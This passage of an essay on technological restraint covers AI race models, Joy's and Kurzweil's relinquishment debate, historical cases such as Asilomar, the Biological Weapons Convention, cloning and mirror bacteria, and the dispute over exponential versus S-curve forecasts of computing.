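Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

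| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity makes every case safer, and it removes the danger altogether for two teams that know neither team's capability. Adding teams increases the danger throughout this table. That pattern fails outside the table when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. A higher μ always reduces the danger, since taking risks then gains less ground on an abler rival.

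Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. This complicates the case for inspections. An inspection makes restraint easier if it shows that a rival has stopped, but it may make the race more dangerous if it shows how close the rival is to finishing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

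They recommend building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, merging teams, and perhaps making agreements that move everyone away from the equilibrium. "Friendly teams make friendly AIs," they write. Someone who thought competition fixed the outcome would have little reason to give this advice. But their model assumes that every team races, so it cannot be evidence that every team must. It is relevant to how a race would go if Vinge were right that one will happen.

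### When competition forces a technology on people

Games like these describe a choice made at one moment. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, wanted to explain patterns that last for centuries. In a 2015 article, he tried to defend technological determinism against historians and sociologists who used the phrase mainly as an insult. Those scholars had looked closely at how technologies developed and found people arguing, improvising and choosing among designs. Over longer periods, the same history also shows trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thought both observations could be right at their own scales, and that military and economic competition connected them.

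Dafoe explained the mechanism in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization. Responding to an older saying that technology merely opens a door, he said it is "military–economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology until one of them uses it to gain wealth or power. Its neighbors must then adopt the technology too or risk losing their resources to that group. Even without any fighting, the fear of a future war can be enough to make them adopt it.

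On this account, a technology becomes hard to refuse when it gives a real advantage in war or trade, somebody has already adopted it, and the adopters can reach those who have not. A style of painting gives no such advantage, so societies can freely adopt or refuse it.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. Dafoe says the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them a stipend not to make guns, and that Japan kept a feudal order with samurai at the top for roughly two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted a bombardment to stop. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

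The case is good evidence that a country cannot hold out alone forever against armed rivals. Japan did keep its freedom for about 200 years first, which Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, attributed to the sea, since a state on the open steppe would have felt the threat much sooner. Japan was also refusing something that others already had, so in the terms of the tables above, it had stopped while its rivals raced. Its fate is much weaker evidence about what happens when all the leading powers hold back from a machine that none of them has yet built, because nobody could threaten them with that machine as Perry threatened Japan with his ships.

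Dafoe does not treat the pressure as constant. He says that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era and that a more global culture may weaken its influence, though governments still respond to warnings about falling behind an adversary. He argues that studying such pressures is useful because people who want to change history should know where the system will counteract their efforts, so that they can work elsewhere.

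### "Absent defeaters"

Philosophers who took up Vinge's and Good's ideas kept the forecast of superintelligence but allowed that its development could be stopped. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that human-level artificial intelligence will exist before long, that systems more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it.

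A defeater, for Chalmers, is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent beings. He is careful not to define it as anything that would prevent a singularity, since the argument would then say little more than that superintelligence will come unless it doesn't. He sorts defeaters into two kinds:

- **Situational defeaters** are unfavorable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy.
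- **Motivational defeaters** are a lack of desire to go on or a decision to prevent others from doing so, by legal, financial or military means.

A treaty against superintelligence would be a motivational defeater, the kind Chalmers thinks most likely, ahead of wars and shortages. He also says it is far from obvious that there will be any defeaters, and he doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely.

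His doubts sound much like Vinge's. He discussed with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether their government might try to prevent such machines. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only raise the chance that a foreign power built them first. This is only what they expected, but in an assurance game that expectation makes racing the better choice. If officers in other countries reason the same way about the United States, each side's prediction helps make the other's true.

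Chalmers also worked on the gap in Good's reasoning. His argument requires what he calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He concedes that returns might diminish instead, but finds this unlikely because small differences in ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. But Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. If he is right, the explosion may not happen even if nobody prevents it.

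In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes a "Technological Completion Conjecture" that rests on a different condition. If scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, money and policy affect the order in which capabilities arrive but not which ones people eventually obtain. A neglected technology gets easier to develop as instruments and related knowledge improve, until "even a tiny effort" is enough.

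The conjecture seems at first to rule out preventing the Singularity by giving up AI and keeping the rest of science. Research in general would continue under such a ban, so the condition would still be met, and the conjecture implies that someone would eventually reach the Singularity by another route. Von Neumann had similarly argued that only an end to all technological progress would work.

But Bostrom offers the claim as a conjecture and describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research continues around it. A permanent and successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore cannot be used to prove that a ban must fail, since anyone who thinks a ban could last has a reason to reject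 the conjecture.

Bostrom's conjecture also gives no dates. It would be consistent with a ban that lasted two hundred years, the length of time Japan went without guns in Dafoe's account, and with a decision to obtain the capability and never use it.

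## 2000 to 2026: Bill Joy, Kurzweil and the record of giving up technologies

Bostrom's conjecture allows that people might leave a technology undeveloped for good, and Bill Joy wanted them to leave several undeveloped. In the autumn of 1998 he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference and got part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's next book. Alarmed, he began showing passages to friends. Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) explained to readers of Wired why he did not share Hillis's calm.

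### Why Joy thought the new technologies were different

Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology (building materials and machines atom by atom) and robotics because their products might be able to copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a microbe or machine that doubled its numbers every hour would grow from one escaped copy to about 17 million within a day. In Joy's worst case, taken from Drexler, artificial bacteria outcompete natural ones and reduce the living world to dust in days.

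Causing such a disaster might also take few resources. The first nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to be large. Joy wrote that "knowledge alone" would be enough for the new technologies, and people can copy knowledge freely. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for sale.

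If Joy was right about this, even a tiny minority becomes dangerous. Suppose 100,000 people knew how to engineer a plague, and each had a one-in-100,000 chance of wanting to release it. The chance that at least one would want to is about 63%. The threat of retaliation, which may restrain a government that wants to survive, would do little to restrain that person.

Joy considered and rejected two other ways out. Moving to other planets would leave most of humanity behind, and the emigrants might take their problems with them. Defensive shields, such as the protective nanomachines that Drexler had proposed, might attack the living things they were supposed to protect, as the immune system does in an autoimmune disease. Joy therefore argued for relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

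Joy did not list the experiments he would forbid, so it is hard to tell how much research he wanted to end. He thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, and his main worry about genetic engineering was that somebody would use it to make a plague. He was more definite about enforcement, proposing that inspectors check computer networks as well as laboratories, with new protection for intellectual property to make the inspections tolerable to companies. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle when necessary. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

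Joy gave historical examples of both failure and success in giving up weapons. The physicists at Los Alamos started building the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy thought this was probably because of momentum. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear work under the Baruch Plan, which the United Nations never adopted. His example of success was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Governments followed it with treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

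Joy wrote that Americans had realized these weapons would take an enormous effort to create but would then be easy for hostile states or terrorists to duplicate. This is the best argument in the essay, because it gives a powerful country a selfish reason to stop. Vinge's argument assumes that an advance benefits whoever makes it, but a country whose enemies can cheaply copy its weapon pays for the research and then has to face the weapon itself.

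### Kurzweil's three levels of relinquishment

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that October. He shared Joy's fears about self-replication, and said he often ended up defending Joy against skeptics who thought the technologies were impossible. He disagreed about how much people should give up, and distinguished three levels:

- Total relinquishment would renounce all technology, as Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" who killed three people, had demanded.
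- Broad relinquishment would give up a whole field, such as nanotechnology.
- Fine-grained relinquishment would give up particular dangerous products or designs while research in the field went on.

Kurzweil rejected total and broad relinquishment, partly because the benefits and dangers of technology are too entangled to separate. He quoted Kaczynski, whom he named only afterwards, as saying that medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, so nobody can keep the good parts of technology and drop the bad. Von Neumann had said much the same when he wrote that the lions could not be separated from the lambs. This is a strong objection to abandoning biology, but a much weaker one to abandoning a specific product, such as tons of weapons-grade anthrax, which doctors do not need.

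He also argued that if responsible researchers left a field, the work would continue underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. This is more true of some technologies than others. A small group might hide a laboratory bench but not an airliner factory, and it would have trouble buying specialized equipment or hiring people without attracting attention.

Kurzweil wrote that giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. That is a reasonable description of a country giving up electricity, but not of one giving up a technology with few buyers.

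Kurzweil's best-known claim, that only a world dictatorship could stop progress, comes from *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), not from the 2000 article. He writes there that broad relinquishment "would require a totalitarian system to implement", and a little later that the only conceivable way to stop the advance "on all of these fronts" would be "a worldwide totalitarian system that relinquishes the very idea of progress". The later sentence is more plausible because it concerns halting genetics, nanotechnology and robotics at once. But it leaves open whether a treaty or an ordinary law could stop one of them, or one product of one of them.

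Kurzweil doubted that even a dictatorship would make people safe, because it would deprive responsible researchers of the tools to develop defenses. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More called Joy's plan a "utopian fantasy" that coercion would turn into a "frightening dystopia".

Kurzweil accepted fine-grained relinquishment. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists should not develop machines able to replicate in the natural environment. He also favored a design in which replicating machines have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server, and he described safety regulation as "essentially fine-grained relinquishment". If engineers can agree not to build a machine that they could build, then some technologies can be withheld without a police state, and he and Joy are arguing about which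 ones. Kurzweil himself called their disagreement one of "granularity".

Kurzweil limited this concession by making exceptions for space probes and for a planetary defense system, whose machines he expected would eventually need to replicate. He also admitted that a sufficiently determined opponent might be able to defeat each of the safeguards. He put more trust in defense and offered computer viruses as a test case, since antivirus work had kept the damage to "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers. But people can restore a computer from a backup. Kurzweil answered that society would respond far more vigorously to something lethal, which is probably true, but the response might still come too late.

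Kurzweil blamed Greenpeace and other campaigners for delaying vitamin A rice by at least five years, while half a million children a year went blind from the deficiency. This was his best evidence that restraint does harm, but it also counts against his view that restraint is futile. If he was right, activists delayed a valuable technology for years without an army or a world government.

### The pause on gene splicing

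Kurzweil and his opponents both cite the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, DNA spliced together from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that tumor genes from the virus might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiment.

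By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as creating self-replicating DNA with genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the second as joining DNA from animal viruses to self-replicating DNA. Time's *DOOMSDAY* cited only one earlier case of such self-policing, in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

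Many scientists protested the pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted about seven months. Kurzweil says ten, which fits if one counts from the April meeting that produced the letter. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, and most agreed to resume the work under strict rules.

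The National Institutes of Health issued those rules in July 1976. They matched the precautions to the experiment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. No legislature passed the controls it had proposed, but the agency paid for most of the research and could withhold the money. Imperiale and Casadevall point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025) that companies that took no federal money complied voluntarily.

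The precautions had only small drawbacks, though not everyone had expected this. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts how Francis Black of Yale told an earlier meeting that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer. The danger also turned out to be small. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, reported that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

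Scientists in competing laboratories stopped promising work because of a risk they only suspected, which is good evidence against the claim that a ban always drives research underground. But it is poor evidence that they would have stopped for good, since they wanted the field to go ahead and feared that outsiders would write the rules if they didn't. Berg doubted that the same approach would work on later disputes. In 1975 the scientists had settled the matter before an entrenched opposition could form, whereas later issues already involved economic interests and religious and ethical conflicts.

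### A treaty without inspectors

Biological weapons are a harder test, because the United States and the Soviet Union were military rivals. President Nixon ended the American offensive program on November 25, 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the Soviet government decided at about the same time to build a large program around the new biotechnology.

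The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It now has 188 member states but no provisions for verification, partly because a weapons program is so hard to identify. The Soviet Union joined, but it and then Russia ran an illegal program for nearly two decades in five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories with civilian cover, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Western governments learned the program's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) judged it far more capable than any other known program. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* says there is still considerable uncertainty about whether Russia has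 dismantled what it inherited.

Joy's essay, published eight years after the second defection, cites the convention as a source of experience with verification. The convention was a poor example. Vinge could have cited the same history to support his view that banning a technology only hands it to somebody else.

But greed for advantage does not fully explain the Soviet program. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports a finding by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the program. Officials appear to have expanded anthrax production because they wrongly believed that the United States was still making it too. In an assurance game, a mistake like that is enough to restart the race. Inspections might have corrected the mistake, but they might not have stopped the program, since the mistake explains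 the growth in anthrax production better than it explains the decision to build a large program at all.

The United States lost little by giving up these weapons, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Imperiale and Casadevall find no documented case in the convention's first fifty years of one state attacking another with a biological agent, though a 1925 ban on their use and the difficulty of aiming a disease may be part of the reason. Scientific advances are adding to the strain on the treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) calls the present a "defining test" for it. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants measures that also cover AI-enabled threats and threats to agriculture.

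### Supersonic airliners, cloned people and edited embryos

In the 1960s many people in aviation assumed that supersonic passenger travel was coming. Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in 1971, after a campaign against its cost, noise and possible effects on the atmosphere. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land. The British and French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mostly across the Atlantic, and the two governments never recovered the cost of developing it. The American ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it.

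The US ban on supersonic airliner flights over land was easy to enforce because nobody could break it in secret. Its effect is harder to judge. Concorde burned so much fuel per passenger that airlines might have lost interest anyway, but the ban also closed overland routes whose revenue could have funded a better aircraft. Whether or not the loss of supersonic travel counts as restraint, it left travelers with several extra hours on long flights.

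People have held back from human reproductive cloning more consistently. Since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries have outlawed it, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, even though the United States has no federal law against trying. The method also fails often. Chinese scientists who announced two cloned monkeys in 2018 had implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get them, and few doctors would risk that many failures in women. Demand is low too, and Kurzweil calls human cloning the least interesting application of the technology. Disgust, law, danger and low demand all discourage human cloning, so the case can't show how well law would work alone.

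Embryo gene editing, which makes changes that later generations can inherit, has more potential customers, because parents might pay to spare a child a disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. In 2019 eighteen scientists from seven countries called for a moratorium on such births. The rules failed to prevent the first breach, but the punishment may have discouraged imitators. The restraint is already under commercial pressure. In 2025 the American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced plans to research embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. If the method ever becomes safe, a continued ban will mainly harm families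 who carry those diseases.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria do not exist, whereas in the other cases somebody had already built the technology, or something close to it, before the restraint began. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognize it.

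In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections and, without natural enemies, spread through ecosystems. Some of the scientists had been working toward mirror cells. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts. They thought building one was probably at least ten years away.

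The decision by scientists to stop working toward a mirror cell comes closer than anything else to what Joy asked for in 2000, which was to give up a self-replicating technology before it exists. It is also fine-grained, since chemists can go on making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The scientists who stopped therefore lost a research goal but kept most of their field. However, they have not yet had much temptation to abandon this voluntary restraint, because nobody can build a mirror cell. Each advance in ordinary synthetic biology will make one easier to attempt.

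### Surveys of technologies not pursued

A few selected cases can support almost any view of history, so several researchers have looked for more. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues that "restraint is not radical". She lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that people have greatly slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and much medical research. By her account, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year.

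Grace also notices long delays that nobody intended. Alexander Fleming saw mold kill bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn the mold into a drug until 1939, when hundreds of thousands of Americans were dying of bacterial infections each year. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are "feebler than commonly thought". She adds that countries can often coordinate without an explicit agreement. Many barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, even though she thinks these technologies would make them more competitive.

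Her colleagues looked at three cases more closely. The AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which somebody might have expected to profit substantially from a technology but refrained because of harms that would mostly fall on others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes the results:

- Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost, but climate scientists and activists have blocked most of the research.
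- Nuclear power has met outright bans, as in Italy, and safety rules that raised American construction costs about tenfold.
- In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers ran the first only after several vaccines had passed conventional tests.

Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its development, as nuclear power illustrates. The cost of a technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time the total amount built doubles. If that fraction is 20%, five doublings bring the cost down to about a third of the original. An industry that stops after one doubling still has costs at 80% of the original, and these high costs become another reason not to build. Opponents of geoengineering cite the lack of evidence that it is safe, but the evidence is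 lacking partly because opponents have stopped the experiments.

Regulators and ethics boards tend to be cautious because the public blames them if they approve something harmful but seldom if they block something useful. This incentive can sustain restraint for decades, whether or not it is wise to hold back.

A taboo among scientists can hold for a long time and then collapse quickly. Researchers avoided geoengineering for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. Researchers continued to avoid outdoor experiments after they had begun writing about the subject.

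Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, covered a wider range of cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog. They include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and a planned Soviet forerunner of the internet that a committee canceled. He counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered, most of which ended without a bomb. Maas has said his longlist contains about 160 candidates, many of which need much more analysis.

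He thinks historians and the public underestimate restraint because they notice the missiles that remain after a failed treaty more than the weapons that were never built. People may also decide in hindsight that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than national self-interest would predict and better than many people expected at the time.

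Some of his examples are weaker than others. He attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to a belief that gasoline cars were more masculine, but gasoline cars could also travel much farther before refueling. English builders neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them, not because anyone had decided to hold the technology back. Some technologies fail without any restraint. In their reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid recalled predictions from the 1950s that every house would have its own nuclear power plant.

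### What lasting restraint had in common

Skeptics can accept all these cases and still deny that they show much, because many were delays. Gene splicing resumed after seven months, and strep A vaccine trials after about thirty years. Such cases refute the claim that nothing can interrupt a technology, but they are compatible with the claim that it always arrives in the end. Still, thirty years matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to use the time, and Grace replies that people wrongly treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

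A more damaging objection is that people mostly gave up things that offered them little profit. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason for doubting its own cases. A cooler planet may be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but no company can charge the world for it. The profit column in the table below refers to what the people who held back could have earned for themselves.

| Technology | Private profit forgone | Could outsiders detect a breach? |
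|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | Small during a short pause | Usually, through funders and publications |
| Biological weapons | None; the benefit was military | Rarely, without inspections or defectors |
| Supersonic flight over land | Uncertain, probably modest | Yes, by ear |
| Human cloning | Small | Yes, by a genetic test, if anyone suspected it |
| Heritable gene editing | Possibly large if it becomes safe | Often, by a genetic test of the child and parents |
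| Large-scale solar geoengineering | Small for any one company | Yes, from the atmosphere |
| Nuclear power | Large in some countries | Yes, during construction |

Nuclear power is the main exception to the objection about profit. AI Impacts estimates that switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, some of which utilities and their customers would keep. Nuclear plants are also very easy to detect, and countries that restrained nuclear power could use coal or gas instead. Having a substitute seems to matter, as it did when the United States gave up biological weapons but kept nuclear ones.

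Restraint lasted longest where outsiders could detect violations, where those who refrained had another way to get most of what they wanted, and where a few funders, regulators or professional bodies controlled access to the work. Acting early also helped, because an established industry has employees and shareholders who will fight to keep it. Public revulsion could make up for weak laws, as it has with cloning in the United States. The Soviet program shows that signed agreements are unreliable when violations are hard to detect.

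Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a project needed many steps with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. He says AI fits this description badly and lacks many of the features that helped governments agree on weapons bans. AI Impacts expects social norms to carry over to AI better than the other lessons do. It also notes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a policy that prevents most of them removes most of the danger. Stopping nine out of ten AI systems would not be enough if a single one could endanger the world.

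## 2002 to 2020: whether the exponential is a law

By Kurzweil's figures, computing got cheaper through two world wars and the Great Depression, but this shows that nobody can stop the trend only if whatever drove it would keep working when people tried to interfere. Kurzweil thinks there is such a driver, because each generation of technology helps engineers build the next. If he is right, the exponential is something like a law, but otherwise it may only describe what a great many people chose to pay for.

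### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, was Kurzweil's most persistent critic, but he had also supplied some of Kurzweil's data. Modis had collected lists of the most important turning points since the Big Bang, and Kurzweil used them to show milestones arriving ever faster. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) wrote that the lists were poor. One had reached him without dates, so he supplied them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some of the data came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil also included Modis's average of the lists among what he counted as fifteen independent sources.

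Modis, who admitted giving up on *The Singularity Is Near* around page 150, objected mainly to the shape of the curve. "Nothing in nature follows a pure exponential," he wrote. He preferred the logistic curve, an S-curve whose growth rate is proportional both to the growth so far and to the growth still to come.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) tried to estimate how far a growing trend is from its ceiling. An S-curve looks exponential early on, but when it has reached a share p of its ceiling, that exponential is higher than the curve by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which Modis thought most people would notice. So a trend that still looks exponential has a ceiling at least seven times its present level.

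That is only a minimum, so Modis needed a separate argument for a maximum. He argued that nothing below about 10% of its final size can have a serious impact on society, just as a seedling less than a tenth of the height of the full-grown tree can still be destroyed by rabbits. Since computers plainly did have an impact, he reasoned, they had roughly a tenfold rise left. In 2006 he had allowed a factor of up to 100, which would keep even the most powerful computer ever built below 10²⁵ operations a second, while Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰. It is hard to see why a rule about seedlings should apply to computers, and without that rule Modis has no upper limit.

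Modis's forecast for chips was partly right. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold before leveling off in the late 2020s. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had about 7 billion transistors that year, and each of the two pieces of silicon in its 2024 flagship had 104 billion, about 15 times as many. Doubling every two years would have given 64 times as many, so growth slowed as Modis predicted, but it still exceeded his eightfold limit.

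Modis did much worse with the internet. In 2005 he concluded that the rush to get online was over, both in America and elsewhere. American use has since passed his 72% ceiling. He expected use in Europe not to rise much above 67%, and use in the rest of the world to grow from 18% to 33% in ten years. He attributed some of the European shortfall to temperament, noting that Europeans own fewer cars and never went to the moon. He allowed for a second wave after a lull of about a decade, but the lull never came, and more than two-thirds of the world's people are now online. Modis had fitted his curve to people using desktop computers, before phones became a common way to get online.

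In his reply to Modis, printed with the 2012 chapter, Kurzweil makes a similar point about computing. He agrees that any single method follows an S-curve, but says engineers switch to another when it nears its limit, as they did in moving from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. His law covers basic measures such as calculations per second per dollar, whose growth continues from one method to the next. He says the number of people online was never such a measure and would "obviously" saturate. He puts the physical limit on computing trillions of times higher than 2012 technology.

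Modis replied that a chain of small S-curves adds up to a larger S-curve, which has a ceiling of its own. Kurzweil accepts that there is an ultimate limit but puts it about 25 powers of ten higher. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about the future of AI are more philosophical than technical, because they depend on what people assume about how technology develops over the long term.

Kurzweil's data on a century of computing include only four handovers from one method to the next, so the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. A crude rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four handovers, that gives an 83% chance of the next one, but only a 50% chance of the next five in a row. Someone who knows about chips can make a better forecast, but the support for it comes from that knowledge rather than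 from the count of past handovers.

Modis also made forecasts from the milestones. The exponential that he fitted to them put the next ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after 2022. His S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update written twenty years after his first article, Modis notes that nothing on the scale of nuclear energy or the internet appeared on the exponential's dates, and he counts this as confirmation of his view. Someone else might count the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 as a milestone. The answer depends largely on who chooses the milestones, which was also a problem with Henry Adams's phases. Modis partly admits this. When a woman told him that he should have included Facebook, he wondered whether recent events simply look larger than old ones.

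Both sides of this dispute assumed that technology would follow its curve, whichever curve was right, regardless of what people did. Modis noticed that American road deaths had hovered around 24 per 100,000 people a year since the 1920s, and inferred that society was regulating itself. He applied the replaceability argument to people who restrain technology, writing of Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars: "Had he not done it, someone else would have." He compared the environmentalists who fought nuclear power to puppets. The American rate of road deaths is now about half of what Modis called its natural level. He attributed the early part of the decline to people flying instead of driving, but seat belts, air bags and drunk-driving laws are a more likely explanation for most of it.

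### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft and founder of a brain research institute, published "The Singularity Isn't Near" with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They granted that hardware might keep improving but asked where the software would come from. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software, which people could get by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Neuroscience would have to speed up enormously for people to understand the brain well enough by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

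Allen and Greaves thought the opposite was happening. *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of arguments, reproduces passages from their article that describe a "complexity brake": the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons. They added that major breakthroughs do not arrive on schedule.

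A week later, Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that they had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored *The Singularity Is Near*. His best point was that the design of the brain has to fit in the human genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, so the brain cannot be an endless collection of unrelated details. This limits how complicated the basic design can be, but it is weaker evidence of how long the design will take to work out. Biologists have had the genome for more than twenty years and still cannot work out the brain's design from it.

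He gave better evidence on software in his reply to Modis. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had studied a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

Both sides expected the brain to matter more than it has. Kurzweil called reverse-engineering the brain one of his main theses. The large AI models of the 2020s came mostly from training artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text and images, and neuroscientists contributed little beyond the original inspiration. So the brake Allen and Greaves described applied to a route that engineers largely avoided. Their more general suspicion, that each step of research takes more work than the last, could still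 be right about computing. The AI researcher François Chollet makes the point more sharply in *The Singularity is not coming*, where he argues that science advances in a straight line even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. He also objects to treating patents as a measure of progress, because patent counts measure how many people a field employs.

### Moore's law as a managed target

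Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. Neither number came from physics. By the 1990s the chip industry was also using them as production targets and had begun to organize itself around them.

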